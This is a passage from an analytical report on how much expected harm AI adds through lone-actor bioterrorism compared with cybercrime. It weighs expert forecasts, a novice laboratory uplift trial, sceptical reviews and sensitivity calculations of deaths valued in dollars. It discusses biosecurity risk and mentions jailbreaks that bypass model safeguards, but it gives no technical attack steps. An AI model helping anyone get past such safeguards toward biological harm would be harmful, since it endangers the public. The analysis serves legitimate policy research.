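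Righetti leaves out better-resourced attackers partly because he is interested in what AI adds. Several of his sources suggest that groups with moderate resources could already succeed, so AI might make less difference to them. But AI could also allow skilled people to do more damage than they can now. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a discussion among experts, distinguishes the risk of giving more people existing abilities from the risk of increasing what the most sophisticated attackers can do. Righetti's main scenario deals almost entirely with the first risk. His second scenario touches on the other, but the attacker still acts alone.

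States have had by far the largest biological weapons programmes. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on its programme. CNAS thinks states are unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near future, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It also warns that policymakers have underestimated the danger of accidents in the routine work of well-meaning scientists. AI could increase that danger if it led to more high-risk research. Estimates of how many people want to commit mass murder don't account for such accidents.

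Attacks with non-contagious agents have usually killed few people. Righetti calculates that it would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people, to cause 1,000 expected deaths. But a very large attack on a city could kill far more. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that one on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks a lone actor couldn't carry out such an attack but an organised group possibly could. The model leaves out these attacks, although they are one of the few other kinds of biological attack that could kill as many people as an epidemic.

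The headline figures also exclude economic disruption. In an appendix, Righetti estimates this at about $570,000 for each death, or $1.4 trillion for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. He also counts no harm from the 80% of attacks that don't cause an epidemic. A failed attack that killed a few hundred people would still be a disaster, and the fear it caused could close schools and businesses.

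### Can terrorism be quantified at all?

Many specialists doubt that this kind of calculation works for terrorism. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they have seen thousands of valves. Terrorists are few, and they can adapt to what is published about them. Experts can also reach very different answers with similar models. Righetti gives the example of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who did so for nuclear terrorism, and there is little chance of finding out which of them was right.

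Multiplying the average success rates of many steps also gives an answer that is too low. Someone who has managed the hardest step is probably unusually capable, so they are more likely than average to manage the next one. Righetti warned his reviewers about this bias and tried to allow for it in his own estimates by judgement rather than with a formula.

He accepts most of the criticism, but replies that AI companies and governments have to decide how strict to be anyway, and that a decision made without numbers still depends on assumptions about how likely an attack is. Writing these assumptions down lets other people see which ones matter and change them, so he published an interactive version of the model. He also follows the advice of researchers who accept such models with reservations. They recommend keeping the models simple, explaining the reasoning in words and asking experts with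 different views. He presents the result as one input to a decision.

This is a good defence of building the model, and the discrepancies in the share of people who would try an attack illustrate it. A report that only called the risk "low but serious" would have been just as uncertain, but nobody could have noticed that its main text and appendix disagreed by a factor of 30.

The estimated sevenfold increase from AI is more robust than the estimated number of deaths, because an error that changes the baseline and the AI scenario by the same factor cancels out when one is divided by the other. If the true baseline is 70 deaths a year, for example, AI would still raise it about sevenfold, but it would add only about 400 deaths instead of 12,000. A comparison with cybercrime losses depends on the number of deaths added.

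## What do expert forecasts and laboratory trials say about AI and biological risk?

In a 2025 survey, the median expert thought one advance in AI would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. That advance had already happened when the survey was published. But in a trial that summer, novices with AI completed laboratory work no more often than novices with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and we can infer little from it about trained biologists or the models of 2026.

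### The 2025 forecast

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Each estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had a specific ability.

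| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers.

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all non-experts could actually make a virus sounds far more dangerous than one in which an AI matches a top team on a written troubleshooting test, yet the median estimate for it is slightly lower. The experts may have thought that an AI able to match a top team would help skilled people as well as novices. They may also have treated both scenarios as "AI gets much better at biology" and raised their estimates by a similar amount.

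Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. When the institute later asked a different group a similar question, a quarter answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

The 0.3% baseline is twice Righetti's central estimate of 0.15%, but the two cover different events, since his includes only lone actors but counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The forecast gives only a probability, so the expected deaths depend on the toll assumed for each epidemic. If every epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. At Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would add 30,000.

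The last row of the table combines several safeguards. AI companies would keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody could download one and strip out its protections. They would also defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

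This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much AI companies could achieve alone. Screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so part of the reduction could be in the risk that exists without AI. The estimate also applies only if all of these measures are adopted, which is well beyond what most governments currently require.

### Has the risk already risen to 1.5%?

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI can probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second ability from the scenarios. These advances do not by themselves show that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

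To see why this doesn't follow, consider one forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. If *p* is the chance of passing and *x* is the risk if AI fails, then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *x*

Since *x* can't be negative, *p* can be at most 20%. With *p* at 10%, *x* is about 0.17%. A consistent forecaster who learns only that AI has passed should therefore raise their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

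But a forecaster who expected AI to pass in 2032 would also take a pass in 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing unusually fast at everything, including coaching people through practical work. That inference could account for much of the 1.5%. If the model that passes turns out to be bad at this coaching, the forecaster should lower the estimate.

The estimate is also for 2028, and safeguards have changed since the survey. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened theirs in 2025 as a precaution.

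The institute ran a later survey after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. This is a rough check on the conditional forecast, because the respondents were different and some may not have known about o3's result. But if passing the test had been as alarming as that forecast implied, the median should have been higher.

### A laboratory trial with novices

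Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus. They had equipment and materials but very little instruction, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The models, which included o3, ran without their usual safety classifiers.

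Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without it. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

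Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% and 40% in its two groups. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The group with AI showed signs of a smaller benefit. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap on keeping cells alive (69% against 55%). More of its members also completed each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps than in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they added it after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

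Righetti's main AI scenario requires AI to raise science and engineering graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points. The trial's results imply a 95% interval for AI's effect from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. Mid-2025 models therefore probably didn't reach his threshold, at least for people like these participants. But most participants had not yet graduated, and they had eight weeks instead of the three months in his scenario.

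Their 6.6% success rate without AI is higher than the 1% that Righetti assumes for graduates, but the trial was easier because participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The virus was also relatively simple to make, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

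### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
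|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated both the novices and the AI. Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Perhaps people who do this work every day have forgotten how hard it was to learn. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

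The same forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results of the trial. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, although the same researchers write that most forecasters slightly lowered theirs. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

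Such small changes are reasonable because the trial tested one route to an epidemic. A forecaster who worried mainly about states, laboratory accidents or trained biologists had little reason to revise their forecast.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying result would change the estimated risk of an outbreak. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in success would roughly double the estimated risk. This would happen if, for example, novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, their share grew to 0.5 points, and the other 0.2 points stayed the same.

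Righetti's sevenfold increase is proportionally much larger than the forecasters', but the absolute increases are closer. The forecasters' scenario adds 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk, and his adds about 0.9.

If half of novices succeeded with AI, the forecasters' median forecast would reach 1.3%. They expect a much lower success rate for the AI group, with a median prediction of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

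### How much weight do the forecasts deserve?

Forecasters in the 2025 survey badly underestimated how soon AI would match expert virologists on a written test, while those in the later survey overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. These errors suggest that expert opinion is a poor guide to what AI can do in biology, but not that experts consistently exaggerate or understate the danger.

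No one can yet score the outbreak forecasts themselves, and a 2028 without an outbreak would hardly help to choose between them.

Earlier forecasts show that informed people can disagree widely about more extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters and biorisk experts gave similar median estimates, 1% and 0.85%, of the chance that a natural pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity. But for human extinction by 2100 from any pathogen, natural or engineered, the superforecasters' median was 0.012% and the biorisk experts' was 1.01%, 84 times as high.

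That difference would largely determine any estimate of expected deaths. Applied to eight billion people and spread evenly over 78 years, the experts' figure comes to about a million deaths a year, and the superforecasters' to about 12,000.

Only seven biorisk experts answered the extinction question, and they may have been more worried than most because the organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk. The organisers also kept this question out of the tournament's debates because they feared that participants might discuss dangerous information, so neither side had to defend its figure.

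Williams also finds it puzzling that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific causes, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Either some forecasters failed to connect these causes to the overall risk, or the experts were thinking of a cause that the tournament didn't ask about. Forecasts of extinction therefore seem much less reliable than forecasts of a particular kind of epidemic in a particular year, and even those vary enormously.

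### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence available at the end of 2024 and concluded that it didn't support popular fears. RAND compared plans by people who used AI and the internet with plans by people who used only the internet, and found no significant difference among 45 participants. OpenAI found none among 100 participants. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but published few details. An earlier classroom exercise seemed more alarming, but it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that the students would have learned less from a search engine.

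These results are limited evidence of safety because a small study can easily miss a real effect, as the novice trial shows, and the models tested were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Peppin and colleagues don't claim that future models will be harmless. Their more lasting argument is that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Nobody had measured whether better information led to success at the later steps.

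In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done entirely on a computer from about 5% to more than 17%. The study's claim that novices became "4.16 times more accurate" refers to the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. In the laboratory, however, there was no clear benefit. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) likewise concludes that AI mainly helps with digital work.

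CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is sceptical for a different reason. It thinks even non-experts can already find the basic information and resources to cause biological harm without AI, and that focusing on AI may distract from older gaps in biosecurity. Peppin and colleagues instead stress how hard an attack remains. Both arguments imply that AI adds relatively little risk. But if CSET is right, the world already faces a serious risk that limits on AI models would barely reduce. The current risk is low if Peppin and colleagues are right, though it could rise if AI ever helped with the steps that now stop people.

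Screening DNA orders makes sense on either view, because it works whether or not an attacker used AI. CSET also argues that policies should address specific combinations of people and tools, since a safeguard that stops a novice may not stop a state laboratory.

### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the novices failed. Better models could make a large difference if the chatbots gave the novices bad advice, but might not help much if the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice.

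There is evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often misled them.

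Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, looked closely at one of the core tasks, which begins with planning that people can do on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 77 participants with AI had got the planning right, but only 12 completed the task, so poor practical skills seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

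If all 60 participants who began the task had used a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed it. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who spotted bad advice were likely to be more careful in the laboratory too. Participants would also have had to complete the other core tasks, and only 18% of the AI group managed the hardest of those.

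Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but the evidence comes from testing models on old problems, not from watching people use them. As of autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

People may also fail to get the most out of a better model. According to the Hindustan Times, leading virologists averaged 22% on the written troubleshooting test, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, beginners seem to lose much of a model's benefit when they don't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

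Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university-level biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly work faster and solve problems more easily.

The novice trial's most serious limitation as a guide to overall risk is that it did not test trained biologists. In Righetti's model, most of the risk before AI comes from people with biology PhDs. If AI doubled their success rate in the laboratory, as he assumes, and helped nobody else, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from about 0.77% to 1.4%. No comparable laboratory trial has tested whether a doubling is realistic for trained biologists. It could be too high, since many already have the skills AI would teach.

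Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, discussed its lessons in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. He thinks the result shows that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, but he warns against basing decisions on it alone. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. He recommends a new round about every six months. Trials with experts will be harder still, because it is difficult to recruit whole teams of them, to define success in original research, and to run such a study without creating something dangerous.

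## Which harm is larger when both are put on one scale?

Cybercrime is currently estimated to do about $500 billion of harm a year, far more than the $17.5 billion expected from lone-actor epidemic attacks without advanced AI. The two risks are much closer in how much harm AI could add. If AI met the conditions of Righetti's main scenario, the extra expected deaths would be worth about $105 billion a year. AI would have to raise the cost of cybercrime by about a fifth to do as much damage. But the $105 billion estimate relies on medians, and expected harm is a mean. With a rough estimate of the mean, the required increase in the cost of cybercrime is nearly 90%.

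### The calculation

Neither Righetti nor Lukosiute and colleagues compare the two threats, although Righetti worked on both studies. The break-even percentages, sensitivity tests and estimated means below are this report's own calculations from their published figures.

Righetti values a death at $8.75 million. His baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is then worth $17.5 billion, and the 12,000 deaths that AI adds in his main scenario are worth $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. (In his conclusion he attaches the same $100 billion to 14,000 deaths, which is the total with AI and not the increase.)

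The $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime is nearly 30 times the biological baseline and is equivalent to about 57,000 expected deaths. Even at the top of Righetti's 90% interval, the biological baseline is 35,000 deaths a year, or $306 billion, well below the central estimate for cybercrime. The ranking would reverse only if the biological estimate were near the top of its interval and the cybercrime estimate were near the bottom of its own.

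A much more pessimistic view of biology would also reverse this result. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the biorisk experts' estimate of the chance of human extinction from a pathogen implies about a million expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million each, that is $8.75 trillion, more than 17 times the cost of cybercrime. The superforecasters' figure of 12,000 deaths comes to only $105 billion. Both forecasts include natural pathogens and every route to an engineered one, so they don't measure the risk from lone actors. But someone who accepts the experts' figure has little reason to think cybercrime is the larger problem, even without AI.

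### How much would AI have to raise cybercrime?

No one has a good estimate of how much AI adds to cybercrime, so it is easier to ask how much it would have to add to match the harm from AI-assisted biological attack. The table divides the value of the added deaths by $500 billion.

| Estimate of AI's effect on biological risk | Added deaths a year | Value | Matching rise in cybercrime costs |
|---|---|---|---|
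| 2025 expert forecast, 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 1,200 | $10.5 billion | 2.1% |
| Reviewers of the lone-actor model | 6,000 | $52.5 billion | 10.5% |
| Lone-actor model, main AI scenario | 12,000 | $105 billion | 21% |
| 2025 expert forecast, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 30,000 | $263 billion | 53% |
| Lone-actor model, AI also helps identify more dangerous pathogens | 50,000 | $438 billion | 88% |

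The first and fourth rows both use the median expert's answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The first is a floor, because the question covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and the fourth uses Righetti's average toll. (In the last row, Righetti's executive summary gives 50,000 as the total with AI instead of the increase. On that reading AI adds 48,000 deaths, and the matching rise is 84%.)

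The evidence on cybercrime is consistent with much of this range. Depending on the assumptions, the FBI's data on AI-related losses fit a rise of about 1% or one of more than 25%, so they don't show whether AI adds more expected harm through cybercrime or through biological attack.

The percentages also hold only if AI raises spending on cyber defence by the same proportion as losses. About $100 billion of the $500 billion is defence spending. If AI raised only the $400 billion in losses, they would have to grow by 26% to match Righetti's main scenario.

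The comparison depends on whether today's AI models meet both conditions of Righetti's main scenario, because his estimate of 12,000 deaths a year applies only if they do. The models of mid-2025 probably didn't, and those of 2026 may or may not. Suppose there is a 25% chance that today's models do, and that they add nothing to the risk if they don't. The expected increase is then 3,000 deaths a year, valued at $26 billion, and a 5% rise in cybercrime would do as much harm.

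Comparing a future biological capability with today's cybercrime would be misleading, because a model that could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work would probably also be much better at hacking and fraud than the models criminals used in 2025. A fair comparison would estimate how much the same model adds to the expected harm from both cybercrime and biological attack, and nobody has published such estimates.

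Security companies also use AI, so AI may add little to cybercrime overall or even reduce it. Righetti's main scenario holds constant the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths, so it leaves out AI that helps detect outbreaks or design vaccines. The biological figures in the table should therefore be compared with a cybercrime estimate that also leaves out defensive AI, which would probably reduce both harms.

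### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from Righetti's main AI scenario and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption changed | Biological harm added by AI | Yearly cost of cybercrime | Matching rise in cybercrime costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $105 billion | $500 billion | 21% |
| Value a death at $2.7 million | $32 billion | $500 billion | 6.5% |
| Value a death at $14.2 million | $170 billion | $500 billion | 34% |
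| Add economic losses from epidemics | $112 billion | $500 billion | 22% |
| Leave out stolen money | $105 billion | $225 billion | 47% |
| Make a larger allowance for unsurveyed fraud | $105 billion | $740 billion | 14% |
| Use the top of the cybercrime interval | $105 billion | $1 trillion | 10.5% |
| Use the bottom of the cybercrime interval | $105 billion | $100 billion | 105% |
| Use the lower rate of attempted attacks | $3.5 billion | $500 billion | 0.7% |

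**The value of a life.** The two alternatives in the table are the OECD's world average and the US Department of Transportation's current figure. Righetti lists several others in his appendix, from $1.3 million to about $7 million. One of them, $3 million, assumes that a year of life is worth $100,000 and that each person who dies loses about 30 years. He labels this value "preferred" in his table and repeats it in the heading above, but he may have changed his mind while writing, since he uses $8.75 million to match American government practice.

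A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which gives some support to the lower values. Righetti allows for this by assuming that losing a given share of income is equally bad for everyone, and by measuring harm in dollars lost by someone with the world's average income, about $14,000 a year.

This adjustment would leave the cybercrime total roughly unchanged, because Lukosiute and colleagues scale losses by each country's output, which assumes that people everywhere lose the same share of their income. But if willingness to pay for safety rises in line with income, the right value for every death, rich or poor, is what someone with an income of $14,000 would pay for safety, which is much closer to $2.7 million than to $8.75 million. Someone who wants to count all lives equally and give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person therefore has good reason to use the lower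 value. AI would then have to raise cybercrime by only 6.5% to match the expected harm from biological attack.

**Economic losses.** Righetti estimates that an epidemic costs the economy about $570,000 per death. Including these losses raises the AI increment by only 7%. COVID-19 provides a rough check on his estimate. In his appendix, he puts the pandemic's loss of world output at 5.3%, or about $5.3 trillion at his rate of $1 trillion per percentage point. He also cites a World Health Organization estimate of 15 million deaths, which gives about $350,000 per death. That figure could be twice as high if output took a second year to recover, so $570,000 looks reasonable.

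Milder epidemics cost more per death. McKibbin and Sidorenko, whose estimates Righetti uses, expected an epidemic with 1.4 million deaths to cost 0.8% of world output in its first year, and one with 142 million deaths to cost 10.5%. At $1 trillion per percentage point, this is about $570,000 per death for the milder epidemic and $74,000 for the more severe one. People stay at home and governments close schools well before the death toll peaks, so a frightening epidemic that kills relatively few people could still cause enormous economic losses. The average pandemic in the Lloyd's scenario costs $13.6 trillion over five years. If an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths cost that much, economic losses would add about $5.4 million per death, and the matching rise in cybercrime would be 34%.

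A fair comparison would include indirect losses on both sides. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out most lost production and all lost trade secrets. They report that total costs were about three times direct costs in each of RAND's three models. RAND was measuring potential losses, so this ratio is only a rough guide. But if it held for the $200 billion that businesses lose, the yearly cost of cybercrime would be $900 billion and the matching rise would be 12%. Including indirect losses on both sides might therefore make cybercrime look worse relative to biological attack.

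**Stolen money.** Counting theft as a transfer leaves $225 billion, so the matching rise goes up to 47%. On this view, the kind of crime AI increases also matters. If AI helped scammers steal another $105 billion and changed nothing else, a strict count of resources would add only the scammers' own effort. To produce the matching rise, AI would have to cause more damage that victims must repair, or force them to spend more on protection. Ignoring the victims of fraud entirely would also be odd, for the reasons already given, so 47% is best read as an upper limit for this assumption.

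**The size of cybercrime.** The American survey may have missed enough fraud to raise the total to $740 billion, but that would lower the matching rise only from 21% to 14%. Moving from one end of the 90% interval to the other changes the matching rise tenfold.

Changing the number of attackers has a larger effect than any other change in the table. At the lower rate of attempted attacks that Righetti's appendix supports, AI adds only about 400 deaths a year, and a 0.7% rise in cybercrime would do as much harm. Better evidence on how many people want to start an epidemic would therefore help more than any refinement of the cybercrime figures in determining whether AI adds more harm through biological attacks or through cybercrime.

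Combining assumptions widens the range. The matching rise is 4.4% using the OECD's value of life and the $740 billion estimate. It is 79% if we use the Department of Transportation's value, include economic losses and leave out stolen money. People who agree on the facts of biology and terrorism could still arrive at any figure between these two, depending on their assumptions.

The baseline ranking is much more stable. Even under the second set of assumptions, all of which raise biological harm relative to cybercrime, the 2,000 expected deaths are valued at about $30 billion, compared with $225 billion in cybercrime losses.

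### The median is much lower than the mean

The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is a median. Righetti labels the central values in his summary chart as 50th percentiles, and he asked his reviewers for the same percentile. Comparing expected harm requires the mean, which is several times higher.

Righetti's own figures show part of the gap. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI at 1.05% and the average toll at 2.5 million deaths. Together these give about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the 14,000 he reports, mainly because 2.5 million is a mean. His range for an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is only 1 million. Dividing 14,000 by 1.05% gives 1.3 million, so the typical toll in his simulation seems to be about that size, with a few much larger epidemics pulling up the average.

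Even 26,000 is probably too low, because 1.05% is itself a median. His interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to almost 13%, and values near the top raise the average considerably.

A rough estimate of the full mean is possible if expected deaths follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithm follows a bell curve. Righetti uses this distribution for many of his inputs. In a bell curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

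σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

and the ratio of the mean to the median is

e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4.1

The mean with AI is then about 58,000 deaths a year. The same calculation for the baseline gives about 8,000, so AI adds about 50,000.

| Method | Deaths added by AI | Value | Matching rise in cybercrime costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the medians | 12,000 | $105 billion | 21% |
| Median chance of an epidemic × average toll | 22,500 | $197 billion | 39% |
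| Rough difference between the means | 50,000 | $438 billion | 88% |

The reviewers' medians imply that AI adds 6,000 deaths. Their intervals are even wider than Righetti's, so the same method raises that figure to about 31,000. The harm from those deaths is valued at roughly $270 billion, equal to a 54% rise in cybercrime losses.

The cybercrime estimate needs much less correction. An interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion implies a mean only about 1.3 times the median. If $500 billion is a median, the mean is about $640 billion, and AI would have to raise that by 68% to match the biological increment. This adjustment may be unnecessary, because Lukosiute and colleagues built their total from average losses.

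Using mean estimates therefore makes AI-assisted biological attack look much worse relative to AI-assisted cybercrime. An AI system that met Righetti's conditions would have to raise the cost of cybercrime by well over half to do as much expected harm through cybercrime as through biological attack. At baseline, cybercrime still does more expected harm, since 8,000 expected deaths are worth about $70 billion, below the bottom of the interval for cybercrime.

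How far to trust this correction is hard to judge because so much of the mean comes from extreme cases. In a lognormal distribution this wide, the most pessimistic 5% of cases contribute about half of the mean. In Righetti's model, those cases have more than about 300,000 expected deaths a year. With an average toll of 2.5 million, reaching that number would require a yearly chance of an epidemic attack above 12%. A critic who thinks that is impossible could drop those cases, which would cut the increase due to AI by about half, to roughly 25,000 deaths.

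Righetti warned his reviewers about this problem. His example was a hypothetical epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is about 1.05 million deaths, although he gives it as 1.4 million. A lognormal distribution with a range of 100,000 to 10 million gives 2.7 million, because it allows for some epidemics that kill 100 million. He suggested cutting off the distribution at a believable worst case. So the estimate of 50,000 could easily be too high by a factor of two. But the median of 12,000 is too low as a measure of expected harm, and using it to compare the two threats would understate the biological one.

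### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 90% interval for the cost of cybercrime spans a factor of 10. The interval for expected deaths with AI, from 1,200 to 305,000, spans a factor of about 250. In dollars it runs from $10.5 billion to $2.7 trillion. (In his conclusion, Righetti gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion, but the 250,000 deaths at the top of the range he quotes there would be worth $2.2 trillion.)

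Most of the uncertainty about cybercrime losses is measurement error, because the losses have already happened and somebody knows about most of them. If the British survey asked businesses for the cost of all their incidents instead of only the worst one, Lukosiute and colleagues wouldn't have to guess that the total is three times as large. They also call for similar surveys in several countries, which would reduce the need to scale up British and American results to the whole world. With enough money and a few years, researchers could probably narrow the interval a lot.

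The biological estimate depends mostly on judgement about something that hasn't happened. Righetti considers the evidence for his inputs strong for the number of people with the relevant education and money and for the toll of natural epidemics, but weak for success in the laboratory, the number of people who would try and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Multiplying these inputs together widened his reviewers' ranges, which typically spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

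Laboratory trials can reduce the uncertainty about what AI adds to people's skills, but they can't measure intent. Even a perfect record of past plots might be little help in predicting what people would do once AI made an attack easier.

Cybercrime is well measured compared with bioterrorism, but AI-assisted cybercrime is not. The factor of 10 applies only to total losses, and the plausible range for the part that AI adds includes zero and negative numbers. Murray and colleagues' simulation of a single type of ransomware attack with the AI of late 2025 had a 90% interval that spanned a factor of about 200, almost as wide as Righetti's.

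Because the biological estimate is so skewed, AI may add more expected harm through biological attacks even if it is likely to add more harm through cybercrime. Suppose AI raises the cost of cybercrime by 50%, or $250 billion at the central estimate. Suppose also that both increments follow lognormal distributions, with a median of $105 billion for biology and intervals as wide as the ones above. The chance that AI adds more harm through biological attacks than through cybercrime is then only about one in three. Yet the biological increment has a mean of about $430 billion, compared with $320 billion for cybercrime. Someone who could remove only one of the two threats, and wanted to prevent the most expected harm, should therefore choose biological attack, even though cybercrime would probably do more.

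Errors in the cybercrime estimate will also show up much sooner than errors in the biological one. If AI doubles fraud, banks and police will notice within a few years, even if they can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. But whether Righetti's estimate of a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic is exactly right or ten times too high, the most likely result over the next ten years is no attack.

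## Should a rare catastrophe count for more than its average yearly loss?

A catastrophe should count for more than its average death toll if it could cause damage that smaller losses never do, such as the collapse of a society or human extinction. The case for giving extra weight to an epidemic that kills a million people is much weaker. Many of the usual arguments for it are instead reasons to think that the estimated average is too low or leaves out part of the harm.

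Suppose one threat kills exactly 10,000 people every year. Another has a 1% chance each year of killing 1 million people and otherwise kills nobody. Both kill 10,000 people a year on average. Over a century, the first threat kills 1 million people for certain. The second has a 37% chance of killing nobody, a 37% chance of killing 1 million and a 26% chance of killing 2 million or more.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two risks with the same expected deaths. A catastrophe-averse person would prefer the steady 10,000, while a catastrophe-neutral person has no preference. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, as the dollar comparison of cybercrime and biological attack did.

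### Social collapse and irreversibility

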